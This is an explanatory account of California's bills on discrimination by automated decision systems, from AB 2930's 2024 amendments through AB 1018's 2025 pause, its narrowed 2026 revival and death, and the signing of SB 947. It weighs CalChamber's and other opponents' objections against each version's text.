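AB 331 had banned "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact, which might have reached conduct that was otherwise legal. AB 2930 came to define algorithmic discrimination by reference to "unlawful discrimination," meaning acts that already violated state or federal law. This removed the risk of a new and stricter standard. It also made CalChamber's argument that existing discrimination law already covers software harder to dismiss, because the bill no longer prohibited any new kind of discrimination. The bill would still have added a duty to look for discrimination beforehand, which was the reason Bauer-Kahan had given for AB 331.

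### The August amendments and the end of the bill

As introduced, AB 2930 covered decisions in areas such as housing, education, employment and health care. The last version covered far fewer. In employment, it applied only to decisions about pay or promotion, hiring or firing, and automated task allocation that determines important conditions of a job. It also covered access to government benefits and services, and penalties imposed by government. The August 28 amendments mostly replaced the term "automated decision tool" with "automated decision system," which suggests the narrowing came in the previous round, on August 15.

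The definition of a deployer no longer included government agencies. In May, the bill had given state agencies until 2031 to comply fully, but in August it dropped both that schedule and their duties. A private company that sold a state a program for detecting benefit fraud, like the one in Michigan, would still have had to assess the program because the company was a developer, but the state agency using it would not.

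Removing the other areas from the bill settled several of the coalition's complaints. Landlords would no longer have to worry about prospective tenants opting out, and emergency rooms would no longer have to notify patients about software that sets the order of treatment. But the bill would also no longer have covered the NAACP's main example in 2023, the algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were.

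Within employment, AB 2930's last version was broader than AB 331 because it dropped the requirement that a tool have a specific purpose. It covered software that produced a score, classification or recommendation if an employer used it as a "substantial factor," meaning anything capable of altering the outcome. AB 331 had required a "controlling factor." A general chatbot might therefore have counted if a manager asked it whom to promote and took its recommendation seriously. Employers would also have found it harder to avoid the bill by arguing that a recruiter made the final choice. Capitol Weekly had forecast a narrower scope, and the last version did cover fewer kinds of decision, but it covered more kinds of software.

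Bauer-Kahan also made concessions on the burden of assessments. AB 2930 would have exempted deployers with fewer than 55 employees, up from fewer than 25 in AB 331. As in AB 331, the exemption applied only if the tool had affected no more than 999 people in the previous year, and small developers had no exemption.

Larger employers got some relief from the duplicate assessments that the coalition had criticized. A hospital that bought a program to rank job applicants, for example, could have started using it without doing its own assessment if the vendor had done one and supplied the required documents, and if the hospital used the program as intended without substantially modifying it. The hospital would still have had to do its own assessment every year afterward. The vendor would still have had to analyze the risk of discrimination from "the deployer's use," as under AB 331.

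These changes did not get the bill to a vote. On August 31, 2024, the last day for the Legislature to pass bills that session, the Senate moved AB 2930 to the inactive file at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. This does not mean Umberg opposed the bill, because an assemblymember needs a senator to handle a bill on the Senate floor. CalMatters' bill history gives no reason for the move, so the coalition's part in it is as uncertain as its part in the 2023 hold. AB 2930 expired when the two-year session ended, and Bauer-Kahan had to start again in 2025 with a new bill, AB 1018.

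## AB 1018 and the coalition's continued opposition, 2025 to 2026

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 on February 20, 2025. SEIU California (part of the Service Employees International Union) and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it. Like AB 331, the bill aimed to uncover discrimination before a system did harm, but it added outside auditors and a right to appeal automated decisions. By the end of August 2025, it had passed the Assembly and two Senate committees. It died a year later without a vote on the Senate floor.

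### What the 2025 bill required

AB 1018 regulated automated decision systems (ADSs). *Automated decision systems* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the April 10 version of the bill. In that version, an ADS used machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that would "assist or replace" human judgment. The bill applied if anyone designed or used an ADS to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. AB 331 had covered only tools built, marketed or modified for such decisions, and only if the tool was at least a controlling factor. AB 1018 dropped both conditions, so a general chatbot would probably have counted if a manager relied on its advice about whom to promote.

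The bill required developers to complete a "performance evaluation" before they first sold or used a system, and at least once a year afterward. The evaluation had to cover the system's expected accuracy, any differences in how the system would treat or affect protected groups, and whether those differences were necessary. An independent auditor then had to check that the developer had followed the bill's rules for evaluations. Committee staff called the audits "a substantial but controversial provision not found in the prior bills."

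Under AB 1018, a hospital that bought a program to rank job applicants would not have had to do its own yearly assessment. But if the program affected 6,000 or more people in three years, the hospital would have had to hire an auditor to study the program's actual results, by 2030 and every three years after that. The hospital would also have had to notify applicants before the decision, let them opt out, and send a second notice within five days of deciding. Applicants could then have corrected wrong personal data or appealed.

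The table compares the last version of AB 331 with the July 3 version of AB 1018, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025).

| | AB 331, April 19, 2023 | AB 1018, July 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | People harmed by discrimination; public attorneys | Public attorneys; Civil Rights Department; Labor Commissioner, on employment |
| When companies had to submit an assessment | Within 60 days of completing it | Within 30 days of a request |
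| Which agency received it | Civil Rights Department | Attorney General |
| Penalty for not submitting it | Up to $10,000 for each day of use | Up to $25,000 for each day of use |
| Civil penalty for discrimination | None, though individuals could win damages | No separate penalty, but up to $25,000 for any violation of the bill |
| Public access to assessments | No exemption | Exempt from public records requests, with public summaries of audits |
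| Opt-out | Only if the tool alone decided and an alternative was feasible | Generally available, except in medical emergencies and some financial services |

AB 1018 therefore covered more systems and had a broader opt-out and broader penalties than AB 331, but it allowed fewer parties to sue. It also required less of many deployers. The ten-person rental agency that screens 20 applicants a week would have lost AB 331's small-business exemption and would have had to send notices and hear appeals. But its 3,120 applicants over three years would have been well below the level that required an audit under AB 1018.

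### CalChamber's "cost driver" letters

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) set out its objections in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems*, a letter dated April 15, 2025, and sent revised versions under the same title on June 24 and August 13. All three carried the label "cost driver." CalChamber argued that companies would pass the cost of compliance on to consumers, but did not estimate the cost of an evaluation or audit.

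CalChamber repeated much of its 2023 case. It still wanted a right to cure, stronger confidentiality, a ban on local rules and a separate law for each area of life. It also reused its examples of the appointment calendar and the software that judges whether a business is ready to expand. An ordinary calendar did not fit the new definition either. The expansion software was a better example than it had been in 2023, because AB 1018 covered systems that merely assisted a decision, and a forecast that a shop needs no more clerks could affect people's access to jobs.

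CalChamber also had a stronger complaint about fines. AB 331 fined companies only for missing assessments, while AB 1018 allowed a penalty of up to $25,000 for violating any duty, including the duty to send notices. CalChamber pointed out that the bill did not explain how to count most violations. If a court counted each missing notice separately, an employer that failed to notify 5,000 applicants could face up to $125 million in penalties. On September 5, Bauer-Kahan added a list of factors for courts to consider when setting a penalty, which would have made a penalty that large less likely but still possible.

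CalChamber dropped its objection to private lawsuits because the bill did not allow them, and it thanked Bauer-Kahan for leaving them out. It also dropped the emergency room example from its letters, since the bill now made an exception for medical emergencies. To argue against the bill's opt-out, it instead cited algorithms built into MRI machines and blood tests of kidney function, for which doctors may have no good alternative. That objection was reasonable. Bauer-Kahan removed the opt-out on July 17, and CalChamber acknowledged the removal in its August letter but kept several paragraphs arguing against the opt-out.

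CalChamber's main new argument was that very few companies, and possibly only one, could do the audits, and that auditors would see valuable trade secrets without having to meet any professional standard. The April letter overstated the problem by claiming that the bill prevented developers from doing their own evaluations. Under the bill, developers would have done these evaluations, and the auditor would have checked their compliance.

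Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee thought audits would stop companies from cutting corners on safety to keep up with competitors. They quoted a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, called independent audits central to holding AI companies accountable. In the same passage, the agency recommended certifying auditors and said much work remained on standards for them. The passage supports both the goal of the audits and CalChamber's complaint that the auditing profession was not ready. The July amendments removed the direct audit requirement for deployers, but developers would still have needed audits from 2030.

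CalChamber also argued that AB 1018 would change discrimination law. The bill defined "disparate impact" as any differential effect on a protected group, which is broader than the "disproportionate adverse effect" in California's standard jury instruction for employment cases. For example, a medical system that recommends mammograms mostly to women has a differential effect by sex that harms nobody. CalChamber feared that a health care provider could be fined for such statistical differences alone, but the staff analyses describe a duty to document disparate impacts, not a ban on them. The May 1 amendments added that the definitions were only for internal compliance and did not alter civil rights law. CalChamber replied, fairly, that an evaluation could still report a disparate impact where a court would find none.

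The best new example came from staffing agencies. An agency may use AI to search thousands of résumés, including those of people who have never heard of the job. The agency learns whom the search covered only after running it, so it cannot notify them beforehand. The bill also did not make clear whether everyone the search passed over was the subject of a decision. If they were, the agency might owe each of them an explanation and an appeal.

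CalChamber also asked for an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees, a far higher limit than those in AB 331 and AB 2930, and for enforcement by the Attorney General alone. It objected that keeping records for ten years after a system went out of use conflicted with the state privacy law's limits on storing personal data. Bauer-Kahan removed local prosecutors from the list of enforcers in July and shortened the record-keeping period in September, but did not add the exemption.

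### Opposition from courts and public agencies

AB 1018 had more supporters and more opponents than AB 331 had in 2023. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025) lists more than 50 organizations in favor and more than 80 against. Microsoft and Workday, which had backed AB 2930, are not among the supporters listed. The opponents included Los Angeles County, the University of California, the California Medical Association and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts.

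The Judicial Council worried that courts would lose the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Nonprofits, universities and the state of Virginia develop these tools, and they might not bother to meet California's requirements. The council said the tools reduce bias in detention decisions. The NAACP had cited a program that scored defendants' risk as a reason to pass AB 331, so the two disagreed about whether such software reduces bias or adds to it. An independent evaluation could have helped settle the disagreement, but only if the developers were willing to pay for it.

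The same analysis contains the dollar figures that CalChamber's letters lacked, though they are for public bodies rather than businesses:

- UC Health, the University of California's health system, expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that.
- The State Controller's Office expected to need about $1.4 million in each of the first two years, then $761,000 a year, if it used systems that the bill covered.
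- Local agencies, state agencies and the courts might each face costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though the analysis describes the costs to local agencies and the courts as unknown.

These estimates depended heavily on how broadly each agency read the bill. The State Water Board thought the bill might cover Excel workbooks and predicted costs in the millions. The prison system said it used no ADSs but warned of significant costs if the bill applied to the risk assessments it uses for people leaving prison.

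Enforcing AB 1018 would have cost much less than enforcing AB 331. The Civil Rights Department asked for eight positions and about $2.2 million a year, compared with at least 45 positions and $17 million in 2023. Unlike AB 331, AB 1018 would not have required the department to collect every company's assessment.

### The agencies' finished rules

In 2023 the coalition warned that AB 331 would overlap and conflict with rules two state agencies were writing. Both agencies had finished by August 2025. CalChamber reported that the Civil Rights Council's employment rules were due to take effect on October 1. The privacy agency had sent its rules on automated decisions to the state's Office of Administrative Law for approval.

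CalChamber's warning about overlap proved correct, since a California employer that used software to rank applicants could have had to follow the council's rules, the privacy agency's rules and AB 1018. Conflict is harder to show, and CalChamber did not name a duty under one set of rules that would have made it impossible to comply with another. It wrote that it was "difficult to foresee" how they would fit together, much as it had in 2023, when neither the council's nor the agency's rules were complete. The April version of AB 1018 required deployers to follow any further ADS rules from the privacy agency, so those rules would have applied in addition to the bill's own.

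### The votes and the pause in 2025

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 to 16 on June 2, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 2 on July 15, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved it 5 to 2 on August 29, despite the agencies' cost estimates. The September 5 amendments exempted some generative AI systems, among other changes, and the bill was ready for a Senate vote.

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in the Senate on September 12, 2025. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) gives two reasons: more discussion with interested groups and "productive conversations with the Governor's office." She called the pause a commitment to getting the bill right and said the bill had strong support in both houses. According to FastDemocracy, the Senate moved the bill to the inactive file on September 13 at Senator Scott Wiener's request.

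Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns helped scuttle the bill. TechEquity's Samantha Gordon referred to "massive industry opposition" in the same announcement as Bauer-Kahan's statement. This is stronger evidence of the opponents' influence than there is for the 2023 hold, when nobody gave a reason, but it does not show how much of that influence was CalChamber's rather than that of the technology companies, the hospitals or the courts. The reference to the governor in Bauer-Kahan's statement suggests that she also had a possible veto in mind.

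### The revival in August 2026

The bill came back from the inactive file on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended. The Orange County Business Council wrote in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that the new amendments narrowed it substantially. The August 28 text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) requires no performance evaluations, impact assessments or audits. Developers only have to keep records and give deployers instructions and the technical information they need to comply.

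Bauer-Kahan's amendments dropped the requirement to look for discrimination before using a system, which left AB 1018 a bill about notices and appeals. Assessments had been central to every version since AB 331. CalChamber had wanted the notices and appeals removed, and had said in 2025 that it could accept assessments if companies did their own.

The bill now required an explanation only after an "adverse outcome," meaning a decision that denied, ended or materially reduced someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gave them materially worse prices or terms than similar people received. A hospital would have had to write to rejected applicants within 30 days, but not to those it hired. People passed over in a staffing agency's search might still have qualified for an explanation, because the definition included being denied "selection for" an opportunity.

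The text was narrower in other ways. It covered only systems that "profile" a person by using personal information to score them or predict something about them, which excluded the business-expansion software. The bill also excluded spreadsheets, and generative AI that nobody intended or advertised for profiling. It no longer listed criminal justice as a covered area, so the Judicial Council could have kept its pretrial tools. An amendment on August 21 added an exemption related to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

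The August 28 amendments simplified the notices. Before a decision, a deployer could post a general notice on its website that it used an ADS, with instructions for learning more. After an adverse outcome, the deployer had to describe the decision and the system's role to the person affected. That person could then ask which personal characteristics the system had assessed, where the data came from and which factors had most influenced the outcome.

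### The floor alert

The opponents still urged senators to vote no. The Computer and Communications Industry Association's *Floor Alert* uses the same "cost driver" label as CalChamber's letters and ranks the industry's objections.

The opponents' first objection was to the bill's scope. They wanted it to cover only high-risk tools that replace people in making decisions, not tools that assist them. AB 1018 still covered both, but under the opponents' test, the hospital's hiring program would be exempt as long as a recruiter made the final choice, even if the recruiter almost always followed the ranking. The alert does not mention the profiling requirement, which had already removed many of the low-risk tools that CalChamber had complained about.

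The notices and the rights to correct and appeal came second. The alert calls the notices costly, and they would have required some work. But a general website notice costs far less than the individual notices in the 2025 bill, and CalChamber had suggested general notices as an alternative.

The alert also objects that the bill lacked several things:

- **Enforcement by the Attorney General alone, with 60 days to cure a violation.** The bill still let other public bodies sue. The lack of a cure period was a real loss for business, since AB 331 and AB 2930 had at least offered a limited one.
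- **A ban on local rules.** This mattered less than in 2023, because the bill no longer required assessments that a city might duplicate. Cities could still have written their own requirements, as they could without the bill.
- **More exemptions, including one for smaller businesses.** A one-person company would have had to send notices and hear appeals, though it would not have had to test anything.

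The alert lists costs such as finding out which systems the law covers, changing computer systems, training staff and handling appeals, without giving figures. It says the amendments reduced some costs but does not mention that the bill no longer required audits, which CalChamber had called "disproportionately costly."

The last argument concerned Colorado, which passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 and later replaced it with SB 26-189. According to the alert, the new law was a substantial retreat, and the state was still writing the detailed rules. CCIA called the law an "untested regulatory experiment" that California should not copy. The lack of experience with the law was a fair reason for caution. But the alert faulted AB 1018 both for following Colorado and for not adopting its approach to enforcement, under which only the Attorney General enforces the law and there is first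 a chance to cure violations.

### The end of AB 1018 and the passage of SB 947

The last recorded action on AB 1018 came on August 30, when the Senate made it ready for a final vote. *Assembly Daily Summary* (Sepulveda, 2026), which lists actions on Assembly bills for August 31 and September 1, does not include AB 1018. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, confirmed that it missed the Senate's end-of-session deadline and died. Neither source gives a reason, and the bill may have lacked votes, time or the governor's support.

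A narrower bill on automated decisions did become law that year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, according to Alajaji's (2026) report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. The governor had until September 30 to sign bills (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

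SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an ADS to discipline or fire someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) said that no other state had such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on an ADS, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data used. Employers also may not use an ADS to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

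For the decisions it covers, SB 947 is stricter than the last version of AB 1018, which would have let a system fire someone on its own as long as the employer gave notice and allowed an appeal. But SB 947's rules on discipline and firing would not help a job applicant rejected by a hiring program, a tenant screened out by a landlord's software, or a patient whose medical needs an algorithm underestimates.
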